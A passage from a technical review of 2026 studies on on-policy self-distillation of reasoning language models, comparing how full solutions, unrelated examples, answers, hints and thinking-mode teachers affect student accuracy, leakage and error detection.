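On chemistry questions, self-distillation had raised accuracy above GRPO's while making responses shorter and more confident. Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast with mathematics to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set had 2,400 questions of six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions were a random tenth of the same set. The mathematics runs used 14,000 different problems, and the test problems came from other sources. A model needs its hesitations to notice that an approach is failing on an unfamiliar problem, but it can do without them on a type of calculation it has practised hundreds of times.

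They tested this explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter, but with 512 it fell behind GRPO. On unseen problems, GRPO improved as the training set grew. Self-distillation lowered performance the most when the training set was smallest, and even with the full set it stayed below the original model.

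The experiment varied the number of problems but not the subject, so it doesn't show whether the chemistry students would also have failed on unfamiliar chemistry. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they might have. Its models were trained on questions from four scientific fields, and their accuracy on GPQA, a separate set of difficult science questions, gradually declined as self-distillation continued. The improvement in chemistry may therefore be due as much to the similarity between the training and test questions as to the subject.

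### Models that reason at length

In mathematics, the training seems to harm student models most when they reason at length. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied five "thinking models", which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Training with full solutions lowered all five models' average accuracy on two years of AIME and one year of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, by 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. Including repeats with other random seeds, all 15 training runs ended with lower accuracy than the original model. The loss for OLMo-7B-Think was small enough to be chance.

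In their most useful comparison, a content control, they trained the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a larger teacher that either had or lacked the solution.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.2 |
| Larger model, problem only | 39.2 |
| Larger model with the solution | 35.0 |
| Copy of the student with the solution | 30.8 |

Adding the solution to the larger teacher's input lowered the student's score by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 6.5). The gain from the larger teacher without the solution is less certain, since its interval just includes zero. The limit on the length of training responses does not by itself explain the harm from adding the solution. All these runs cut training responses off at 4,096 tokens, far below the test limit of 38,912, which might have taught the students to stop early. But the larger teacher without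 the solution did no harm under the same limit.

The damage depended on how long the models could write. With test limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-distilled models did about as well as the originals or better, because they reached their answers sooner. With 32,000 tokens or more, the originals kept improving and the self-distilled models at best matched them. Giving the copy only the final answer did less damage than giving it the full solution. Switching extended reasoning off in training and on again for the test also reduced the damage. Qwen3-4B scored 59.0% this way, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% when reasoning stayed on throughout.

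Kaur and colleagues also scored the same student text with and without the solution in the larger teacher's input. In a response that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The teacher with the solution assigned "But" a probability seven times lower than the student did, and "wait" a probability 144 times lower. In a response that ended correctly, it assigned one "but" a probability more than 300,000 times lower. Teachers without the solution tended to favor such words.

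The trained students wrote fewer of these words, but the drop was small after accounting for their shorter responses. Per thousand tokens, verification words such as "check" fell from 1.63 to 1.35, backtracking words from 6.45 to 6.29, and hedges from 3.79 to 3.62. Kaur and colleagues say these measurements do not establish a cause. They suspect a broader loss of points where the reasoning could plausibly continue in several ways. When a thinking model could see the full solution, the median share of such points in its text fell from about 8% to 3.5%.

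They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that self-distillation helps models without extended reasoning more reliably. After training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, two such models gained 0.6 points on average, which could be chance, while OLMo-7B-Think gained 1.6.

### Solutions the student never saw

Leakage can be easy to spot in a student's writing. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) quotes a trained model that had worked out whether a sample's mean price was within a dollar of the population's. The model then wrote "But wait, the reference solution says 'No'" and began to re-examine its calculation. Its prompt contained no reference solution, so the model had made up both the solution and its verdict.

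*Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that students wrote about "the given solution" when they had received only a question. The phrase evidently comes from the copy, which does have a solution to cite. Du, Xie and colleagues selected positions where the copy and the student disagreed strongly, and let the copy continue the text for up to 16 tokens. The continuations contained 507 explicit references to the copy's private material and 64 recognisable attempts at a correction. With full solutions, the copy solved 95.9% of 725 training-type problems at least once in eight attempts, up from 76.4% without them. But the student trained on the copy's scores got 56% on AIME 2025, compared with 66% for the baseline.

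*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the habit is. The table gives averages over three competitions before and after self-distillation.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Responses citing a reference (%) | Hesitation words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4 → 52.5 | 13.6 → 66.7 | 13.7 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.3 → 58.9 | 20.0 → 63.9 | 14.2 → 13.6 |
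| OLMo-7B | 63.9 → 60.6 | 20.6 → 32.2 | 12.6 → 12.4 |

The untrained models had no solution to leak, so their 14% to 21% is best read as a background rate. Some problems, such as the grid problem, contain their own example, and a search for phrases such as "in the example" would pick up legitimate mentions of it. The increases of 44 to 53 points in the two Qwen models are far too large for such mentions to explain.

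In the last column, accuracy fell by three to seven points while the rate of hesitation words hardly changed, which complicates the explanation based on lost doubt. The students may still have written "wait" but followed it with an imaginary reference instead of a real check, as in the example from Yang and colleagues. Counting hesitation words cannot distinguish real checks from imaginary references.

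### Links from problem to answer

Yang and colleagues argue that leakage goes deeper than phrasing. Some loss remains even when a student matches the average of its informed teachers, and they ask what the individual training steps do from then on. For a problem with solution r, the step divides into two parts:

g(r) = g* + δ(r)

The first part, g*, moves the student towards the average and shrinks to zero as the student gets there. The second, δ(r), pulls the student towards the probabilities of the copy that has this particular solution. It averages to zero over all solutions, but it does not shrink as the student approaches the average.

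For example, suppose half the solutions to a type of problem begin by factoring and half by substitution. A copy that has read a factoring solution gives "factor" a probability of 0.9, and one that has read a substitution solution gives it 0.1. A student that gives it 0.5 matches the average, but its target on each problem is still 0.4 higher or lower. It could lower its loss further only by predicting from the problem which solution the copy has. Yang and colleagues argue that the updates toward these targets accumulate until the student encodes such links from problem to solution in its parameters, without learning the reasoning that connects them.

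Their measurements match the predicted course of training. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined, while leakage kept rising over 100 steps. The divergence between student and copy fell briefly and then levelled off, whereas the divergence between the student and a separate teacher without the solution fell steadily. Leakage also rose in two variants that trained on only one token per position, either the copy's most probable token or the student's.

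The argument is less secure than the measurements. The proof covers the remaining loss and the division of each step into two parts. It does not cover the interpretation that the second part accumulates instead of averaging out the way random variation between training examples often does. The student could most easily memorise links if it saw the same problems repeatedly, but 100 steps at the main experiments' batch size would cover about 25,600 problems from a set of 123,000, so most would have appeared no more than once.

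A student could also learn leaked phrases, such as "The reference solution says", without storing links between problems and answers. Copies share this habit whatever solution they have read, so it survives averaging, as does the reluctance to write "Wait". Evidence for stored links would have to come from the students' answers, for instance if they answered training problems correctly before doing any of the work but failed on slightly altered versions.

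In Yang and colleagues' remedy, the copy affects how much training changes a token's probability, but not whether that probability rises or falls. If a response is correct, training reinforces all its tokens, with somewhat more weight on those to which the copy assigns a higher probability than the student does. If the response is wrong, training discourages all its tokens, especially those to which the copy assigns a low probability. On five visual reasoning benchmarks, a Qwen model averaged 51.5% before training, 52.5% after self-distillation, 53.9% after GRPO and 56.2% with the new method. The copy could change a token's weight by at most 10% at the start, and its influence fell to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps. Because the copy had so little influence, leakage is unlikely, but the gain of more than two points over GRPO is surprising.

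Other remedies change what the student imitates. Li and colleagues blend the copy's probabilities with the student's own, and give the copy less weight where the two disagree strongly. Chen and colleagues alter the copy's internal activations while it scores, so that it is less likely to refer to the solution and more likely to reconsider. This brought references to the solution back to about their original rate or below. Accuracy ended at 61.1%, 66.1% and 63.3% for the three models in the table. These figures are well above those for ordinary self-distillation, but within two points of where each model started. Shifting the activations in random directions did not help. The remedy undid most of the harm, but there was little sign that the students had learned any mathematics from the solutions.

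### Rules and solutions

Self-distillation works much better when the privileged information is the same for every task. Zhu and colleagues gave the copy a fixed system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and trained the student to behave as if it had the prompt too, which it learned to do with no loss of accuracy. Self-distillation also taught models a style of conversation with fewer samples than reinforcement learning. It failed when the copy had a separate solution for every mathematics problem.

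The averaging argument accounts for the difference. If c is the same for every problem, there is only one informed copy to imitate. The average is that copy, no loss remains at the optimum, and the student can match it exactly. Solutions vary, and the student has to find a compromise between copies that disagree. For the reverse divergence, the best compromise is the geometric mean of their probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

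S(y|x) ∝ Π_c T(y|x,c)^P(c|x)

A token gets a low probability here if one copy gives it almost none, even if another copy gives it a high probability. Suppose one copy gives "factor" 0.90 and "substitute" 0.01, another copy does the opposite, and both give 0.09 to some filler word. If the two copies are equally likely, the student should give about 34% to each method and 32% to the filler, even though both copies gave the filler only 9%. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* describes the result as a policy that no individual teacher endorses.

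Some hints apply to many problems, which places them between a fixed rule and a full solution. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) gave copies the name of a strategy, a way of framing the problem or just the problem's category. Students whose copies saw the best of these hints scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher than students whose copies saw full solutions, and the hints were at most a tenth as long. This fits the idea that information shared across problems transfers better. But when copies saw only the final answer, which is as specific to one problem as a full solution, students scored within 0.2 points of those whose copies saw the full solution. The amount of detail may therefore matter separately from whether the information is shared. Kaur and colleagues note that the developers of Composer 2.5, a coding model, already use short hints of this kind in training.

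Hints that name a strategy are still about the problem at hand, but Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, 2026) trained competitive students even with copies that had read the solution to a different problem.

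## Language models: does the content of the solution matter?

Ichihara and colleagues gave the teacher copy of the model a different mathematics problem with its worked solution, and included a warning that the example was neither a solution to the student's problem nor a hint. They kept everything else the same as in ordinary self-distillation, so the experiment tests whether the content of the solution matters. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament.

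| Model | Before training | Copy with the problem's own solution | Copy with another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

The unrelated solution worked at least as well as the right one for every model. The smallest model has the highest starting score, evidently because it was tested in thinking mode, in which a Qwen3 model reasons at length before it answers. All three students generated their training responses with that mode off, the setting in which self-distillation tends to do the least harm.

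Further runs with Qwen3-4B varied what the copy read besides the problem.

| Copy's extra context | Student's average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One algebra problem with a short, correct solution | 28.5 |
| The same problem with an error in the solution | 29.6 |
| The same problem with a long-winded correct solution | 26.0 |
| Physics problems with solutions | 15.9 |
| The correct answer to the student's problem | 15.3 |
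| The sum 1 + 1 with its solution | 4.3 |
| Nothing | 0.8 |

Repeating a single algebra example for every training problem produced a better student than using each problem's own solution. This fits the averaging argument because the example, like a fixed system prompt, never changes. An error in the example did not make the student worse.

The bottom row is puzzling because the student and the copy both had thinking mode off and received the same problem. Their probabilities should therefore have matched, giving a loss of zero and leaving the student unchanged. Some other difference, perhaps in the wording or padding of the two prompts, must have caused the student to change. The same difference may have lowered the scores for physics and for 1 + 1, so those rows are weak evidence that the example has to contain real mathematics.

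### What a teacher in thinking mode passes on

Kim and colleagues pointed out that the original self-distillation recipe enables thinking mode only for the copy, so a gain may not come from the solution. In thinking mode, the copy's scores favour long reasoning with checks and fresh attempts, even if it has read only the problem.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on three sizes of Qwen3. When the students wrote with thinking off and the copy had it on, average accuracy on tests in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2%. A copy without any solution still raised it to 55.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on privileged information. Reversing the settings, so that the students had thinking on and the copy had it off, lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 36.6% and shortened responses by a quarter. When both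 had thinking on, which removes the confound, accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.7%.

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the copy's mode and context independently. The student models always trained with thinking off. The figures are for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the same three competitions and four training runs.

| Copy's thinking mode | Copy's context | Tests with thinking off (%) | Tests with thinking on (%) |
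|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 19.3 | 63.1 |
| On | Own solution | 33.1 | 65.0 |
| On | No solution | 44.6 | 65.3 |
| On | Another problem's solution | 33.2 | 65.1 |
| Off | Own solution | 19.5 | 64.6 |
| Off | No solution | 20.4 | 64.5 |
| Off | Another problem's solution | 19.1 | 64.9 |

On tests with thinking off, a thinking copy raised the student's accuracy by 14 to 25 points, and a non-thinking copy raised it by about one at most. Adding the right solution to the thinking copy's input lowered the student's accuracy by 11.5 points. Across 18 combinations of model, copy and test mode, the right solution gave the best result in only three, each time by less than a point. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* also reports larger gains from thinking copies without the solution in four of six comparisons.

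The small gains on tests with thinking on are harder to interpret. A non-thinking copy without a solution gives its students almost no new information, yet they gained 1.4 points. Adhinarta and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which may account for some of that gain.

The text of students taught by a thinking copy also showed traces of thinking mode. With thinking off, up to 70% of their responses contained a stray closing marker for a thinking section, although the section had already ended. The original models never produced one. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has no thinking switch, so Adhinarta and colleagues taught it with a separate thinking model from the same family. It gained 13.8 points on average, compared with 3.6 when a copy of itself was the teacher.

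Students can improve this way without seeing a problem. Zheng and Dou (2026), in *Shuffled OPSD*, trained Qwen3 students with thinking copies and found that scores with an unrelated example were within 0.55 points of scores with the right solution at three model sizes. They then removed the problem from both inputs and left only a general instruction. The smallest model, which started at 35.7%, reached 41.8%, compared with 39.3% under ordinary self-distillation. The two larger models did about as well as under ordinary self-distillation, or slightly worse.

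The worked example still helped. When the copy was given no problem, removing the example too lowered the smallest model's score from 41.8% to 37.8%, and switching off the copy's thinking mode lowered it to 39.0%. In related runs, shuffling the example's words lowered scores by 0.7 to 2.4 points. An example can evidently help by showing the copy what a worked solution looks like, whichever problem it solves.

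### Recovery of existing behaviour

The student in these results may be learning nothing new and only recovering a way of working that the base model already had. Shrestha and Tessier (2026) tested this explanation in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, using Qwen3 students with thinking off in both training and tests. When the 8-billion-parameter student trained with a copy of itself that had thinking on, its average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6% to 59.4% if the copy had the right solution and to 60.3% if it had none. After training on science problems, its average on a mostly scientific set of tests rose from 52.8% to 60.7% with the solution and to 60.8% without it.

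In Adhinarta and colleagues' tests, the best mathematics student learned from a non-thinking copy of the model that read solutions to other problems. The student scored 71.9% on AIME 2024, 61.7% on AIME 2025 and 42.2% on the Harvard–MIT tournament. The untrained model scored 75.6%, 68.6% and 45.0% with thinking mode on, so a user could have got better results without the training by turning on that mode.

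Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, sorted test problems by how often the base model solved them with thinking off. Students improved most on the problems it had failed in all four attempts. With thinking on, the base model already solved these problems 62% of the time.

Shrestha and Tessier also tried to detect recovery in the student's probabilities. Let T be the copy's distribution with the solution, N its distribution without the solution, and S the untrained student's. The difference between copy and student then has two parts:

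log T − log S = (log T − log N) + (log N − log S)

The first bracketed part is what the solution adds, and the second is what thinking mode adds. As training went on, the student's predictions moved more in the direction of the second part, but the same calculation with contexts from unrelated problems gave much the same alignment. Using the correct solution increased the student's alignment with the first part by only 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means an identical direction. The change in a student's predictions therefore does not show what the student learned, and the scores are better evidence for recovery.

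Thinking mode cannot be the only source of recovery, because Shrestha and Tessier obtained large gains from copies with it turned off. Adhinarta and colleagues used the same model and obtained no gains from such copies. The two groups used different training problems, response lengths and limits on the loss, and Shrestha and Tessier also penalized repetition when testing the students taught by these copies. We don't know which of these differences matters, so it remains unclear how much a worked solution can help without a thinking teacher.

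### Full, unrelated and answer-only contexts

In their main comparison of contexts, Li and colleagues ran the student and the copy in the same mode. They trained five models: two standard Qwen3 models, a non-thinking Qwen3 model, and two versions of OLMo-3, one with extended reasoning and one without. The unrelated context was a problem and solution from another dataset. They tested each model on 120 problems from four competitions, with eight responses per problem. The table shows average accuracy over the five models, with the change from the untrained models in brackets.

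| Copy's context | Training responses of up to 256 tokens (%) | Training responses of up to 1,024 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 50.5 (+0.9) | 48.6 (−1.0) |
| Unrelated problem and solution | 48.9 (−0.7) | 48.5 (−1.0) |
| Correct answer only | 45.9 (−3.7) | 44.6 (−5.0) |

With longer responses, the full and unrelated solutions tied, but both made the models slightly worse. With shorter responses, the full solution led by 1.6 points and was the only context that improved the models. Li and colleagues found that the copy and the student disagreed most near the start of a response, so a solution may be most useful for deciding how to begin.

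The correct answer alone was the most harmful context, even though it is true and relevant, and it changed the copy's predictions least. Over ten models, the average KL divergence between copy and student was 0.016 with the answer alone, 0.054 with an unrelated solution and 0.108 with the full solution. But a copy that disagrees more with its student is not necessarily a better teacher. Adding a long reasoning trace to the full solution raised the divergence to 0.179 but lowered the Qwen3-1.7B student's accuracy from 35.3% to 30.8%.

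The averages also combine opposite results. Qwen3-1.7B started at 34.0% and gained a little from every context in the table when training responses could reach 1,024 tokens. OLMo-3-7B-Think started at 63.5% and lost four to six points with every context. Since self-distillation harmed OLMo-3-7B-Think whatever the copy read, it makes little sense to ask whether the content matters for that model.

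### Wrong answers and near misses

Li and colleagues also gave the copy wrong answers. They selected problems with whole-number answers and replaced each answer by a fixed rule or at random. Qwen3-1.7B reached 39.9% with the correct answers, 42.2% with the fixed substitutions and 40.8% with the random ones. With correct answers to an ordinary sample of problems, it reached 35.7%. The choice of training problems thus mattered more than whether the answers were correct. OLMo-3-7B-Think again lost accuracy in every condition.

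Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in a control experiment. Their Qwen student gained 2.4 points when a thinking copy was given the right answer, 1.7 when the copy was given another problem's answer, and 1.8 when the copy was given no reference. Most of the improvement did not depend on the right answer, as with the random attention maps in visual question answering.

Whole solutions that end in a wrong answer can also be useful. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) collected correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems from a larger model. With either kind of solution, a four-billion-parameter Qwen student gained 1.95 points on text problems. On problems with pictures, a related student gained 3.7 points with correct solutions and 3.0 with incorrect ones. When the students instead learned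 to reproduce the solutions to the picture problems, they gained 2.1 points from correct solutions and 0.9 from incorrect ones.

To explain the contrast, Radevski and colleagues calculated the direction in which each solution would push the student's probabilities and compared it with the direction for a correct solution. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same.

| Solution that the copy reads | Text problems | Picture problems |
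|---|---|---|
| A second correct solution | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| An incorrect solution | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| The correct solution with only its final answer changed | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A correct solution to another problem | 0.63 | 0.34 |

An incorrect solution pushes the student in nearly the same direction as a second correct one, whereas a solution to another problem pushes it in a clearly different direction and less than half as strongly. Correctness and relevance therefore need separate controls. The larger model had solved each of these problems at least once, so its incorrect solutions were probably close to correct and contained much sound reasoning. The final answer also had little chance to affect the result, because 69% of the students' responses in this analysis reached the 1,024-token limit before stating one. Radevski and colleagues measured the push from unrelated solutions but did not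 train students on them.

### Where the right solution adds something

The best evidence that the content matters comes from Zhang and colleagues. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six references that all ended in the same answer: the bare answer, the central idea, a list of key steps, a polished solution, a summary and a full reasoning trace. Their average lengths ranged from 13 to 4,916 tokens. As in the original recipe, the copy had thinking on and the student trained with it off. Every comparison also included students whose copy had no reference, so any lead over those students is what the reference adds to the transfer of thinking mode.

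For Qwen3-1.7B, the polished solution helped most. Students trained with it gained 3.1 points on 384 test problems, compared with 1.8 without a reference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.2 to 2.4 points, but the difference is not significant after correcting for the six references tested. Two further runs support the result. Replacing the polished solution with one of equal length from another problem lowered the score by 2.0 points, and replacing the key steps in the same way lowered it by 2.2. Both losses remained significant after correction, although each comparison is based on a single training run.

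After 50 training steps, SmolLM3-3B, a model from another family, had gained two points more when trained with the full reasoning trace than without a reference, as tested with thinking mode on. With thinking mode off, it scored 10.6 points lower with the trace than without a reference. By step 100, students trained with and without references had fallen below the original model, though those trained with the trace had fallen least.

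Shrestha and Tessier also found that the right solution helped their smaller students in mathematics. With a thinking copy, the solution improved the 4-billion-parameter model on all three competitions and the 1.7-billion-parameter model on two. In science, however, the smallest model did better on all three benchmarks when its copy had no solution.

Much larger effects appear outside mathematics. In *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Davion and Rui (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without a thinking mode, to match a copy of itself that received a worked demonstration, feedback on an earlier attempt or a rephrased question. On ProofWriter, which asks whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules, demonstrations and feedback raised accuracy by up to 49.5 points from 42.4%, while rephrased questions lowered it. On hard mathematics problems, eight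 of the nine versions made no detectable difference and the ninth lowered accuracy by 7.7 points.

Transfer of a thinking mode cannot explain the ProofWriter gains, but the experiment had no control with unrelated demonstrations, so the students may have learned the form of the answers or a regularity in the puzzles. One student trained with demonstrations gave responses of about five tokens, too few for a written proof.

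### Thirty problems and one model family

Most of these comparisons use mathematics competitions with 30 problems each, so a single problem that changes from always wrong to always right moves a competition score by 3.3 points. Sampling 12 responses per problem reduces chance variation in the responses, but it does not make the 30 problems more representative of mathematics. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, a gain of 4.1 points averaged over three competitions had a confidence interval from 1.3 to 7.1. On tests of this size, Li and colleagues' 1.6-point lead for the full solution could easily be chance, and a real difference of two points could easily appear as a tie. The test with 384 problems was large enough to detect an effect of about two points, and its results showed one.

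Results also vary between training runs. AIME 2024 scores with thinking off had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across Adhinarta and colleagues' four runs with a thinking copy and other problems' solutions. Ichihara and colleagues, Shrestha and Tessier, and Zheng and Dou trained each condition only once. Ichihara and colleagues' largest differences, nine to eleven points on each competition for Qwen3-8B, are therefore suggestive but need repeating.

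Overlap between training and test problems can make the method look better than it is. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a variant in which the copy reads a successful response to the same problem and error messages from the student's program. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 23.1 points on coding problems from training but fell by 2.5 points on new ones, where GRPO raised it by 3.7. The same variant raised chemistry scores from 41.3% to 77.7% but lowered the average over four other subjects and skills by 16.6 points, so the earlier success in chemistry came with losses that a chemistry test could not measure.

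Nearly all the evidence also comes from Qwen models, and Qwen3's thinking switch makes the mode confound unusually strong. Full traces helped SmolLM3 but added little for Qwen, and OLMo-3-7B-Think lost accuracy with every context that Li and colleagues tried. The largest student in these studies had 14 billion parameters. A larger one might make better use of a solution, or have less hidden ability for a thinking teacher to bring out.

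## Language models: can the copy with the solution recognise errors?

In most of the mathematics experiments, the right solution helped students little more than an unrelated one did. This may be because the copy of the model does not detect where the student goes wrong, even with the solution in its prompt. Qiu and Agarwal's *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* tests this possibility on three sizes of Qwen3. Its four-stage audit checks whether the copy can use the solution, whether the copy's token probabilities then favour correct work, whether the student learns from those probabilities, and whether the learning shows when the student works without the solution.

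### Solving problems and spotting errors

The first stage has three tests. In the first, the copy tried problems that it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. In the second, it continued a student's response that Qiu and Agarwal had cut just after the first faulty passage, which two stronger models had marked. A continuation counted as a recovery only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution. In the third, the copy read the beginning of a response and judged whether it contained an error. The table gives percentages.

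| Test | What the copy received | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems solved | Problem only | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| | Another problem's solution | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| | The right solution | 40.5 | 64.2 | 58.6 |
| Recoveries after an error | Problem only | 48.5 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| | Another problem's solution | 41.5 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| | The right solution | 74.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Errors flagged | Problem only | 23.0 | 14.5 | 18.5 |
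| | The right solution | 25.5 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The solution helped the copies enormously with solving and a lot with recovery. Unrelated solutions did not help with either, so the content mattered. Even with the right solution, the copies missed 74.5% to 87% of the errors, and the two larger copies flagged slightly fewer errors than they did without it.

The third test also included correct beginnings from the same responses. A judge that accepted everything would be right half the time, and the copies with the solution were right 45%, 48% and 53% of the time. The largest copy accepted 89% of the correct beginnings and flagged 16.5% of the faulty ones, so it objected only slightly more often when there was an error. Some of the smallest copy's wrong judgements were formatting failures, because 21% of its responses contained no usable verdict, compared with only 3% of the largest copy's. In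 a smaller test on the hard-problem dataset, copies with the solution flagged 20% to 42% of errors, and the solution again gave no reliable benefit.

A copy can recover from an error without recognising it by solving the problem again with the supplied solution. On the hard problems, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced that solution, and fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation. On the other dataset, the source of the main recovery test, only 10% were close reproductions and 88% were self-contained. Reproducing the solution therefore explains only some of the copy's success, but even a copy that writes its own derivation can avoid the student's mistake without recognising it.

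### Divergence as an error detector

Self-distillation trains the student on the copy's probabilities and doesn't require the copy to judge whether a response is correct. The copy might give faulty tokens a low probability even if it fails to report the error. If so, the divergence between copy and student should be larger on wrong responses than on right ones.

Qiu and Agarwal measured this with the AUROC, the same statistic as the AUC in the X-ray experiments. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong response has a larger average divergence than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong responses have average divergences of 0.08 and 0.05, and two right ones have 0.06 and 0.03. The wrong response has the larger value in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

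After 100 training steps, the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.57 with the solution and between 0.50 and 0.56 without it. No difference between the two was statistically distinguishable from zero. The 4B model had an advantage of about 0.08 with the solution for part of its training, but only with thinking mode off. The training loss caps each possible token's contribution to the divergence, and this capped version did no better.

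This test is coarse because it covers only tokens 513 to 1,024 of each response. Responses in thinking mode can run to many thousands of tokens, so the error may often lie outside the scored passage. However, *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) averaged the copy's signals over whole responses and also found no reliable difference between right and wrong responses to the same problem.

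The signal is strong at tokens that often have little to do with errors. When both models were in thinking mode, adding the solution raised the divergence by 0.27 to 0.52 at hesitation words such as "wait", but by only about 0.015 at tokens with digits or mathematical symbols, where a calculation error would often appear. A few tokens can also dominate the average, as in Du and colleagues' data, where 3% of tokens accounted for 52% of the total gap between the copy and the student.

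The copy is also biased towards the method in the supplied solution, so it may penalise a student for correctly using a different one. According to Qiu and Agarwal's summary, Harne and colleagues' *Privileged, but Biased* (2026) traced failures of self-distillation to this bias. In those experiments, the training loss fell while accuracy stayed flat or declined, and the token losses did not separate right responses from wrong ones.

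The copy's probabilities might still be useful for choosing what to write next. To test this, Qiu and Agarwal stopped responses just before an error and had the student write four continuations of 128 tokens each. One rule chose the continuation to which the student gave the highest probability. The other chose the one whose probability under the copy with the solution was highest relative to its probability under the student. The student then finished each chosen continuation four times without the solution.

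| Model | Success with the student's choice (%) | Success with the copy's choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.4 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 79.3 |

Only the smallest model's gain was reliable, and it did not recur on the hard-problem dataset. The training targets did contain useful suggestions. At 135 decision points, choosing with hindsight between the student's preferred token and the target's would have raised the 4B model's success rate by an estimated 11.3 points. But a critic tested on unseen cases could not predict which token to choose (AUROC 0.45).

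### Scores at the error itself

An average over hundreds of tokens could hide a strong reaction at the error. Maniparambil and colleagues therefore marked the faulty sentences in wrong responses to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and measured the copy's reaction in the 20 tokens after the first error. They compared this with its reaction after earlier, correct sentences in the same response, and expressed the difference in standard deviations. They also subtracted the reaction measured with another problem's solution, to isolate the effect of the right content.

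They made the same measurements with a written critique in place of the solution. The critique's author saw the problem, the solution and the student's response, and listed up to five errors, each with a quotation and a reason. The table shows how much more the copy's probabilities shifted after an error than after correct sentences.

| Model | What the copy read | Logic puzzles | Mathematics | Harder mathematics |
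|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Solution | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| | Its own critique | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| | GPT-5.2's critique | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| OLMo-3-32B-Think | Solution | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| | Its own critique | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| | GPT-5.2's critique | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

With only the solution, the copy hardly reacted to errors. It did not reliably lower the probability of the student's faulty tokens, and on the harder mathematics problems the small Qwen copy raised it. With GPT-5.2's critique, the faulty tokens became less likely for every model and task. On the puzzles, the critique made a word such as "Wait" or "But" the Qwen copy's top prediction at 24% of the tokens examined after errors, compared with 8% after correct sentences. With only the solution, both figures were 5%.

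Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires a search in which the response is compared with the solution step by step. A critic writes out this comparison, but a copy that only scores tokens does not. The evidence for this argument is best for strong critics. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a marked error in 57% to 67% of responses, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21% of its own responses and Qwen3-8B in 22% to 27%. These critics had been told that the answer was wrong and could name five places. The Qwen critics' low success rates agree with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that small Qwen models miss most errors even when they can reason before giving a verdict.

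GPT-5.2's critiques also had an advantage in the table, because GPT-5.2 was one of the two judges that confirmed the marked errors. Another test on human-labelled errors gave the same pattern, so this overlap cannot explain the whole effect.

One puzzle shows that a critic can have the solution and still miss the mistake. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, Liam denies the claim "Yara is a knave if and only if she is a knight". Everyone is one or the other, so the claim is always false, Liam's statement is always true, and Liam is a knight. The student decided that Liam's statement was always false and concluded that he was a knave. Qwen3-1.7B then listed five "errors" in the student's work, described each one as correct, and ended with the right answer from the solution. GPT-5.2 quoted the sentence just before the mistake and explained why Liam's statement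 was true.

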